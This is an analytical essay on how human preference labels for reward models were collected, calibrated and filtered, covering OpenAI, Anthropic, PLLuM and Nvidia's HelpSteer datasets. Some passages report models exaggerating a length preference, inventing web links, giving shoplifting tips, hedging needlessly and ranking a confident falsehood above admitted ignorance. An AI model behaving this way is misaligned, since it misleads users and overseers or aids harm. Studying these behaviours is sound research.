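In one comparison from the paper, raters had to weigh coverage against accuracy. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, which covers more of the post but isn't quite what she wrote. The other mentions only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses the general point.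 Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The written instructions list essence above accuracy, which favours the broader summary, but they don't specify how large an inaccuracy would outweigh better coverage. A rater would have to learn that from the researchers' feedback. A new team with only the written instructions might settle on a different trade-off, so the labels may lack what content analysts call external reliability.

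### What the agreement figures show

Stiennon and colleagues report that, on comparisons between summaries from one of their models, raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The margins are one standard error, and chance agreement is 50%. The team presents these results as evidence that its quality control worked.

It worked, but agreeing with the researchers was also a condition of getting and keeping the job. If half of all applicants agreed with the researchers on 80% of comparisons and the rest on 60%, hiring only the first half would raise average agreement from 70% to 80% without changing anybody's mind. This was a sensible way to hire because the labels were meant to match the researchers' judgment, and 77% agreement is real evidence that they were valid for that purpose. It is very weak evidence about what other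 readers want from a summary, because applicants who wanted something else were less likely to get through.

The figure is also oddly high, since raters agreed with one another only 68.6% of the time on comparisons of this kind. If large groups of raters and researchers independently judge the same pairs, agreement between the groups can't exceed the average of the agreement within each group, which here is about 71%. (The difference between the two is the average squared gap between the shares of raters and researchers who prefer a given summary, and a square can't be negative.) The excess might come from sampling error, from the small number of researchers, or from better raters having handled more of the pairs that researchers also labelled. Whatever the cause, the figure doesn't show that the raters understood the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

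The 73% agreement rate among researchers is informative because they were not selected for agreeing with one another. They had designed the task and discussed their disagreements about it, yet they still chose different summaries more than a quarter of the time. When researchers disagree about a pair, a rater can match only some of them, and feedback from one researcher may teach the rater a rule that another would reject.

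Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) advise caution about the 95% figure, citing Muzafer Sherif's 1936 work on how groups come to agree. People want to conform, so the judgment they agree on may be no better than the ones they started with. As with the content analysts' coders, agreement reached through discussion isn't evidence that people would agree when judging separately. It does suggest that the researchers could resolve most of their disagreements by discussing them.

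Combining three raters' labels by majority vote raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Mistakes and differences in taste would both produce this result. Suppose one summary in every pair wins 83% of judgments, whether by raters or researchers. Two raters would then agree on 72% of pairs, as they did in the training data. A majority of three raters would pick the favored summary 92% of the time and agree with a single researcher on 78% of pairs. In practice, the researchers usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred to cover more comparisons.

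### What the reward model picked up

The larger of the two main reward models agreed with researchers 78.0 ± 3.9% of the time on the same kind of comparison, about as often as raters agreed with researchers. It agreed with individual raters 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than raters agreed with each other. It had apparently learned the preferences the raters shared, including much of the researchers' standard.

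The reward model also learned to give longer summaries higher scores. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum length allowed. The preference in the labels could be quite small. On one set of comparisons, always choosing the longer summary would have matched raters 54% of the time and researchers 56%. The reward model seems to have exaggerated this preference. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. Calibrating raters to agree more with the researchers couldn't have fixed this, because the researchers apparently preferred longer summaries too.

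Copying largely disappeared in the 2020 models. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in the larger model's Reddit summaries came from the post, compared with 49% for the same model before it learned from preferences. The starting model may have mattered more than the raters' calibration, because the 2020 models had learned to imitate human summaries before training on preferences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had trained a model in the same order, using labels from raters who had not been calibrated to the researchers, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit.

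The researchers also tended to prefer summaries that copied more. On the set of comparisons used to check length, always choosing the summary that copied more would have matched the researchers' choices 62% of the time and the raters' 58%. The researchers were probably choosing accurate summaries, which were often the copied ones. That supports the more charitable explanation for 2019, since even a careful rater can produce labels that reward copying if the model's own sentences are often false.

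### Why removing doubtful labels didn't help

The researchers measured every rater's confidence and agreement, and tried leaving out the least trustworthy labels. This generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still helped. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement didn't help either.

Doubtful labels can still carry information. Suppose raters pick the better summary only 60% of the time when they are unsure. One such label is barely better than a coin flip, but a majority of nine is right 73% of the time, and a reward model can pool such labels across similar pairs. Removing labels also leaves less training data. The researchers found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discards half the labels helps only if the gain from cleaner labels exceeds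 the loss from having fewer of them.

Pooling doesn't help with errors that raters share, though. The finding about raters covers only people who had already passed the entry test, so it doesn't show that the researchers would have done just as well by hiring everyone.

The researchers still filtered labels when choosing between reward models. They tested the models only on labels that met a confidence threshold, which they set for each rater at a level where they expected 80% agreement with their own choices. They used less confident labels for training but not for this selection. This is reasonable if the aim is to match the researchers' judgments, but it provides little evidence of how a reward model handles comparisons that leave raters undecided.

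Later evidence on removing low-confidence labels is mixed. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) tested Direct Preference Optimization, which uses no separate reward model, on MultiPref with and without these labels. Removing them modestly improved two benchmark scores and slightly lowered a third. A later section covers Nvidia's better results from filtering.

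### Agreement with experts as an entry test

Hagendorff and Fabi propose that researchers first choose experts (language experts for ordinary texts, specialists for technical ones), then refine the criteria and training until the experts agree with one another to "a certain threshold". The experts' labels should serve as a baseline only after that. Researchers would then start with a small group of raters and recruit more only once that group agreed well enough with the experts.

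Hagendorff and Fabi don't suggest a number for the agreement threshold. The OpenAI researchers' 73% would fall well short of the roughly 83% that Krippendorff's lower limit requires for a choice between two options. Hagendorff and Fabi are more specific about raters, who would score summaries on a six-point scale and need at least ten practice ratings within one point of the expert's. That test is generous, because someone answering at random will be within one point 44% of the time if scores are spread evenly.

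Checking the experts' agreement first is a good idea, since there is little point in training raters to match people who can't agree. But if researchers can keep adjusting the criteria and training until the experts pass, the experts may end up sharing a rule that nobody has shown to be right. The raters' entry test has the same weakness.

The agreement threshold also conflicts with another of Hagendorff and Fabi's recommendations. Stiennon and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, they say that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard and that developers should hire raters from the groups affected. Hagendorff and Fabi object that including these groups matters for summaries too, because automatic summaries could influence how people see the world. They seem right,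 since a summary of a custody dispute can be accurate and still leave out what one parent would consider the main point. But experts who represent both parents' views will probably agree less, and the quickest way to reach the threshold would be to replace some of them.

Developers still select raters partly by their agreement with experts. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models that six research institutions built with government funding. Applicants for rating work took a test, and the project selected them partly for consistency with expert labels. All raters then judged 100 samples that experts had already labeled, received individual reports and attended group debriefings. Only those whose agreement with the experts met an unstated threshold could start real work, and senior reviewers kept spot-checking them. *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn,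 Kołos and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 people took part in the work, 31 of them hired through an agency.

Matching experts is the right goal for much of this work. The project wanted raters to check facts thoroughly and put accuracy ahead of readability, and an expert can show that a rater missed a false date in Polish history. Calibration also helps when some raters are stricter than others, a problem that preference pairs normally avoid. Most of the pairs came from raters who ranked four responses side by side, but in 2,307 of the 57,374, different raters scored the two responses and the one with the higher average won. A response could therefore win just because it went to a lenient rater. Training raters to be equally strict improves those labels whatever anyone's preferences are.

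The case is weaker for controversial questions about Polish politics and society. Kocoń and colleagues say that preference data lets a model reflect "collective human judgment", yet they assigned all sensitive prompts to specially trained raters affiliated with one of the six institutions, NASK. They had good reasons, including protecting other raters from distressing material and complying with European law. If the goal is to apply a policy on safe and balanced answers, trained staff are probably the best people to do it. But their agreement with the project's experts can't show that the Polish public would choose the same responses.

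## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant: detailed instructions and loose ones

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described training a general-purpose assistant on human preferences. OpenAI kept much of its summarization procedure, testing applicants for agreement with its researchers and giving detailed instructions to those who passed. Anthropic chose raters for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what was helpful or harmful. Both assistants are long obsolete, but their training labels still show what each approach can and can't measure.

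### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and some were about sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore screened applicants on four criteria:

- Applicants flagged prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
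- They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group and hoped to cover a wide range this way.

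The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flags and rankings, and an average writing score of 6. The researchers made the final choice by judgment. The first three criteria all favored applicants who matched the researchers' views. Only the fourth, which relied on applicants' self-assessments, could bring in knowledge the researchers lacked.

OpenAI changed the instructions as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. At first, raters marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would use the response. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Raters answered these questions and scored each response for quality before ranking the whole set.

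OpenAI published part of the instructions it used for final evaluations, which define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and give examples of each. A helpful response, for instance, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Yet OpenAI's raters disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. People can find instructions clear and still apply them differently, especially when the instructions end, as these did, with a request to use their best judgment.

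OpenAI told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test it, that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. For example, when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately.

### One prompt under two orders of priority

OpenAI told raters labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". The researchers hadn't trained the model that way because they would have had to teach it to refuse some requests. Applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

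One of the published prompts is "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" InstructGPT gave several tips and advised careful planning. Anthropic later tried the same prompt on its own assistant, which apologized, declined and described itself as a chatbot for simple product queries. Neither company reports asking raters to compare the two responses.

A rater following the order of priorities used in training would choose the tips, since the user asked for a way to steal and only that response gives one. Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's tendency to answer such prompts to this order.

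A rater using the evaluation order would start by favouring the refusal, because the instructions class promoting illegal activity as harmful. The more helpful response can still win, but only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The tips are much more helpful to the user, but they are also a lot more harmful, so the refusal wins. (The refusal isn't entirely truthful, since Anthropic didn't build its assistant for product queries, but most raters would probably consider that a smaller fault than helping a thief.)

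Careful raters would agree equally often under either order, but the tips would get the higher reward under one and the refusal under the other. Both labels would be correct, but they wouldn't show which response the raters themselves prefer, because raters can apply either rule correctly whatever their own preferences.

The overall agreement figure would hardly register such a reversal, because few prompts involve this conflict. In OpenAI's data, 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts carry a label for sensitive content. (Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness could be more common, since they can arise with any factual question.)

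Ouyang and colleagues had several models complete sentences and scored the results for toxicity with an automatic tool. When asked for respectful completions, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.196, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3, the older model it was based on. When asked for biased and offensive completions, InstructGPT averaged 0.400 and GPT-3 0.285. A version trained only on responses written by raters, without a reward model, scored 0.256 on the offensive task. The extra toxicity therefore seems to have come from training on the reward, as one would expect if raters had put the user's request first.

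### Would other raters have agreed?

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, who produced no training data and didn't take the screening test. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the raters who produced the training data.

That is surprising, because the screening favoured people who agreed with the researchers, and such people should also tend to agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the result. The held-out raters may have judged easier comparisons, or the screened raters may have noticed subtle problems that only some people catch. OpenAI evidently didn't need the screening to get raters to agree, but the screening may still have made the labels more valid if the goal was to spot sensitive content as the researchers would.

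Held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. But people with very different tastes could agree that InstructGPT did better, because GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. For example, its published response to the shoplifting prompt is a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder.

In a stricter test, the researchers split the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group held out in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by raters in their own training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by held-out raters. (An appendix swaps the two figures, presumably by mistake.) Guessing would get 50%, so the reward models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for held-out raters as for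 raters in their training groups.

This is good evidence that the reward models had learned something the contractors shared, and not just the habits of particular people. OpenAI could probably have replaced some of its contractors with others who had passed the same test and got a similar reward model. But all five groups went through the same screening, worked for the same researchers and used the same chat room. In generalizability theory, the rater would be called a random facet and the instructions a fixed one. If every contractor had learned a rule from the instructions, it would have carried over to the held-out group just as well as a real preference.

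None of these tests involved users. The raters hadn't written most of the prompts and couldn't see what each customer was working on, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. As with the necklace question, they could all prefer a response that didn't suit the person who asked, and the reward model would still predict their choices correctly. OpenAI could have checked for this by asking customers to choose between responses to their own prompts.

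Even that would have covered only OpenAI's customers, most of whom had come through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and don't claim that this group was the right one.

### Anthropic's reasons for looser instructions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a different way of collecting preferences. Anthropic's raters talked with a model, and at each turn they wrote a message, chose one of two responses and continued from there. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. In a separate harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose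 the more harmful response, so the other response was treated as the preferred one in training.

The researchers mostly let raters define helpfulness and harm, because they wanted to test a training method rather than settle those definitions. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data.

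Those 20 were Americans working through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers read some of their conversations and kept the people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be good judges of responses, and a sample of someone's writing was much easier to check than a set of labels.

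Bai and colleagues considered using agreement to measure quality. They had raters review one another's conversations, but found that those who raised difficult topics often got low agreement scores because their choices were harder. Suppose reviewers agree with a rater on 85% of easy choices and 60% of hard ones. A rater whose choices are 80% easy will score 80%, while an equally careful rater whose choices are 80% hard will score 65%. A 75% cutoff would remove the second rater, whose conversations are probably more useful for training. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing all applicants on the same material.

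The guess that good writers are good judges has less support. The researchers compared raters' performance as reviewers with their own opinion of those raters' conversations, and the two didn't match well. The review scores were noisy, so this is only weak evidence against the guess.

Anthropic's method had one clear advantage over OpenAI's, because its raters wrote the prompts themselves and so knew what they meant. Someone who asks about necklaces, for example, knows whether they want a long answer. But these raters were paid to think of requests, and most of them probably didn't need the answers.

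Using two tasks also left most of the difficult choices between helpfulness and harm to the researchers instead of the raters. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and that ratio helped determine which quality took priority when the two conflicted. Anthropic therefore set its priority partly through the mix of data, whereas OpenAI had set one in its instructions. The mix mattered less for larger reward models, which did better on both kinds of comparison.

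### Leaving out weak preferences

Bai and colleagues filtered individual judgments but didn't filter raters by agreement. Raters marked how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers left out preferences at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally. Raters knew to choose the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or both had serious problems, so the filter stopped the model from learning to imitate the slightly less bad of two bad responses.

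The filter can also change which response wins. Suppose ten people judge similar pairs. Four clearly prefer response A, one clearly prefers B, and five very slightly prefer B. If the developer keeps every label, B wins six to four, with a reward gap of 0.41. If the developer drops the slight preferences, A wins four to one, with a gap of 1.39. That may be the better result, since the people who chose A had stronger preferences. But it depends on the developer's decision to ignore slight preferences, which also raises agreement among the remaining labels from 47% to 60%.

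### The web links that didn't work

Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. As they expected, raters did little fact-checking. Raters often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest ways to catch a model making something up.

Anthropic's written guidance covered this problem, so loose instructions are not an obvious explanation for it. In a longer page of instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic warned raters that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites, and advised them to treat any link with great suspicion. One example on the page was a made-up pet-care site. Anthropic also told raters that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and its researchers discussed difficult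 cases with their regular raters over Slack. The instructions were therefore looser than OpenAI's mainly in how they treated trade-offs, and Anthropic did much less to check whether raters followed them.

Filtering by agreement between raters could have made this problem worse. If 80% of raters choose the response with the invented link, a rater who clicks the link and chooses the other response will agree with only about 20% of colleagues, and may look like the worst rater on the project. Comparing raters' labels with those of researchers who had checked the links would have worked much better.

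These choices also show why a sincere preference isn't always the right target. The raters presumably liked the responses with links, but they liked them because they thought the links worked. Most users would want the assistant to learn what raters would have chosen after clicking the links.

The reward model had a related weakness in judging honesty. Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It chose the intended response 86% of the time, while people tested by another company averaged 75%, so it had learned much of what the researchers wanted, even from loosely collected labels. But its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, it scored a polished explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors far above an admission that the assistant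 didn't know.

### Why the agreement figures don't rank the two methods

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. It is tempting to conclude that detailed instructions and screening produced better labels. But almost everything else about the measurements differed too:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
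|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly customers | The raters |
| What raters judged | Four to nine responses to one prompt | Two responses at each turn of a conversation |
| How the developer chose raters | Agreement with researchers, writing and self-assessment | Quality and variety of their conversations |
| Whose labels the figure compares | Raters with other raters | Researchers with raters |
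| Reported agreement | 72.6% and 77.3% | About 63% |

The most important difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreement figures may be whose judgments they compare. OpenAI's figures come from raters judging other people's prompts. Anthropic's compare raters with researchers who were reading conversations the raters had written. The raters may have known something about their own requests that the researchers didn't, so some of the disagreement could be the researchers' mistake.

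Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are to judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters will agree 79% of the time if one response leads by a reward gap of 2, but only 61% of the time if it leads by 1. A difference in agreement as large as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore arise even with the same raters and instructions. For part of its data, Anthropic showed raters responses that a reward model had already picked as the best of several drafts, usually 16, which probably left fewer obvious failures.

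The 63% is also a rough estimate. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is nearly three percentage points. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. On the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This suggests some of the raters' disagreement with the researchers was random error, which the reward model averaged out by learning from many labels.

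To compare the methods fairly, a developer would need to have both groups of raters judge the same pairs and then compare their labels with the same intended target, which neither company did.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) compared what reward models could learn from seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's 2022 data. The study excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

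Their method converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

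Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Some features that helped a response win in one dataset made it lose in another. The table combines this comparison with their separate results on refusals. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, and the Reddit data uses votes on comments. PRISM and Community Alignment are international preference surveys covered in the next part.

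| Feature | Helps a response win | Makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Criticism and emphasis on harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The largest conflict is over refusals. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and the researchers confirmed that the strongest examples were appropriate refusals of toxic requests.

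Instructions probably explain much of this conflict. Anthropic asked raters in the harmlessness task to pick the more harmful response and recorded the other as preferred, so the preference for refusals in those pairs comes partly from how the question was asked. The raters might have enjoyed the harmful response more. LMArena's visitors wrote their own requests and presumably wanted answers to them.

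Instructions are a weaker explanation for the other conflicts, because the people and the conversations differed so much. Reddit users vote on comments they are reading, often for entertainment, and a joke that works there may be annoying in reply to a request for help. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines why models flatter and agree with users, found large differences between datasets in what people talk about. It selected conversations in which users made claims. Those in HH-RLHF were mostly about facts, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves. The LMArena conversations had more invalid claims than those in HH-RLHF.

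Different response pairs can also produce different results under identical instructions. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in tone or in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately different values, so its raters chose between different kinds of advice. Raters can't show a preference about refusals if both responses always answer.

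Raters can reject a feature for reasons that have little to do with their values. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. In one, a user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit was lectured about renting clothes. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalize sustainability even when the user cares about it.

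All these results are correlations, so they can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. The features also captured the least in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where they accounted for only 30% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, compared with 93% on LMArena. They therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's raters, perhaps because it depends on details of the prompt.

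Movva and colleagues also showed how a developer could overrule raters after they have voted. They trained a reward model on LMArena votes and found that it picked the safe response out of four only 8.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills. The original votes probably reflected what those visitors wanted, so reversing them made the labels less accurate as a measure of visitors' preferences, though more useful to a developer who wants its assistant to refuse.

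## Nvidia's HelpSteer data: agreement raised by filtering

Developers can also change what a reward model learns by discarding some of the raters' labels. Nvidia has documented this for HelpSteer2, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, three public datasets it built to train reward models. It reports high agreement between raters, but much of that agreement comes from its rules for choosing which labels to keep.

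### From guidelines to released labels

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American raters hired through Scale AI scored pairs of responses. They rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The guidelines describe every score on every scale and include worked examples. In one, the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, although both get full marks for correctness and coherence. A rater who prefers complete sentences would learn from this example to mark them down, at least on yes-or-no questions.

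Nvidia and Scale then took several steps to improve the labels:

1. Three raters scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it.
2. Nvidia and Scale clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions.
3. They kept only the three annotations that agreed most.
4. Scale had people review every annotation at least twice. It removed the work of raters it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.
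5. Nvidia dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples.

Filtering removed about half of all annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two scored responses each. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

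| Weighted kappa | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After steps 1 to 4 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After step 5 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

### Better labels or fewer labels?

The last increase in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.706 to 0.791, came entirely from selection, because nobody changed a score in step 5. The earlier increase, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of clearer guidelines and reviews with those of two kinds of selection.

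The verbosity scores offer a clue. Step 5 selected on helpfulness alone, and it raised kappa for verbosity by only 0.012. Yet verbosity had gained 0.194 in the earlier steps. If Scale also used helpfulness to pick the three closest annotations, most of that gain probably came from clearer guidelines, reviews or the removal of careless raters. (If it picked annotations that agreed on all five scales, the clue is worthless.)

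The number of excluded annotations also suggests that the reviews mattered. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so keeping three of them and then dropping 10% of the samples would remove only about 21% of annotations. Reviews and the removal of whole raters presumably account for most of the rest. Many of those raters may well have been careless, but removing people for disagreeing with others is also selection by agreement. (Removing raters who contradict themselves is different, and comes up in the next section.)

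The second dataset, released with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), allows a cleaner test. It contains preferences collected alongside the HelpSteer2 scores. After scoring both responses, raters chose one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or said that neither was valid. Three to five people judged each pair, and weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489.

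The researchers then kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. They also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples, and kappa reached 0.878. No rater reconsidered a preference between these measurements, so selection alone raised agreement by more than all of HelpSteer2's steps combined.

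### Five coin flips

If five raters each choose between two responses by flipping a coin, at least three will make the same choice. A developer who keeps only the three labels that agree most will therefore always see perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information about the responses.

The effect is weaker with fewer raters. Four coins split two against two in three cases out of eight, and any three labels kept from such a split include a disagreement. Kappa then averages 0.5. With three raters there is nothing to discard and kappa is 0. A graded scale also weakens the effect when there are five raters, because three random scores are often close without being identical. The table shows the weighted kappa that would result if raters picked every option equally often and at random, and the developer kept the closest three:

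| Raters per response | Two options | Scores from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Five | 1.00 | 0.82 |

HelpSteer2 used five raters only when the first three gave ratings that were far apart. Under this rule, raters who scored at random would still reach a weighted kappa of about 0.67, close to the 0.706 that Nvidia reported at that stage.

Nvidia's raters clearly weren't guessing. Their initial kappa was 0.465, and the average of 3.41 raters per response means that only about a fifth of responses needed two extra raters, compared with 48% if raters had scored at random. A kappa of 0.7 calculated after the developer has kept only the closest three annotations is very weak evidence about the raters, because that selection raises agreement.

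The rule can also change what a reward model learns. Suppose the first three raters give a response 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and the two extra raters give it 1 and 4. The closest three scores, 3, 4 and 4, average 3.67, while all five average 2.4. Nvidia trained its HelpSteer2 reward models to predict the average score, so this response would count as nearly perfect instead of mediocre. That is an improvement if the two low scorers hadn't read the response properly, but the rule removes the two most accurate labels if they were the only raters who noticed that the response had invented a fact.

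Step 5 wouldn't catch such a case, because any five scores between 0 and 4 include three within two points of one another. A response with five usable scores therefore passes the final test no matter how much its raters disagreed. The responses that failed must have had fewer usable scores, or Nvidia must have chosen the three annotations in some other way, for example by looking at both responses together.

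### What raters wrote about their choices

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same selection rules on a larger scale. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs, including some about science and programming and some in 13 languages other than English. The programming raters had worked as software engineers. Weighted kappa after filtering was 0.890, which Wang and colleagues credit to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself.

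The guidelines are more prescriptive than HelpSteer2's. Raters had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They could consider length only if the responses were otherwise tied, and then they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. They were also to choose "slightly better" when the difference was "minor or a matter of personal preference".

Together with the filter, that last instruction removes a lot of personal taste from the training data. If two raters slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to zero. Nvidia published such pairs but didn't train its reward models on them. If the dataset had included the gold-or-silver necklace question and raters had followed the guidelines, its pair of responses could easily have been left out of training.

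Raters also wrote a sentence or two to explain each choice. Wang and colleagues counted how many of these explanations contained common words linked to each quality, such as "accurate" for correctness or "concise" for verbosity:

| Words linked to | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% |
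| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The percentages are lower for HelpSteer3-Preference at least partly because its explanations are less than half as long. Raters mentioned correctness and coherence far more often than length, as one would expect if they had followed the guidelines. But the guidelines would have affected the explanations even if they had no effect on the choices. Raters were told to avoid vague statements and first-person ones such as "I think that...". A rater who just liked the friendlier response would have had to give another reason, and the guidelines listed acceptable ones.

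The raters' choices suggest the guidelines had mixed success. Although the rule for ties favoured the shorter response, the preferred response was on average 8.7% longer than the other in the general data, 10.6% longer in science and 19.4% longer in programming. Longer responses may often have been better, so this doesn't prove that raters broke the rule. But a reward model can't distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length. When Nvidia trained an assistant with the reward model for English, the assistant's average response on one benchmark grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920.

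When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, this assistant also explained the notation, justified its choice of key, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners would find these additions useful, and that many of their general raters were probably beginners in such topics. If most raters preferred responses with these additions, filtering for agreement couldn't have removed that preference.

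In programming, the guidelines probably changed some of the choices too. Raters were told to check whether code had enough comments and followed established conventions. They mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of explanations, compared with 31.3% in the general data, and the length gap between preferred and rejected responses was also largest in programming. But different people judged different tasks, so the instruction may not fully explain these differences. Randomly assigning raters to work with or without the list of priorities would show whether the list changes their choices or only their explanations, provided they chose before being asked for reasons.

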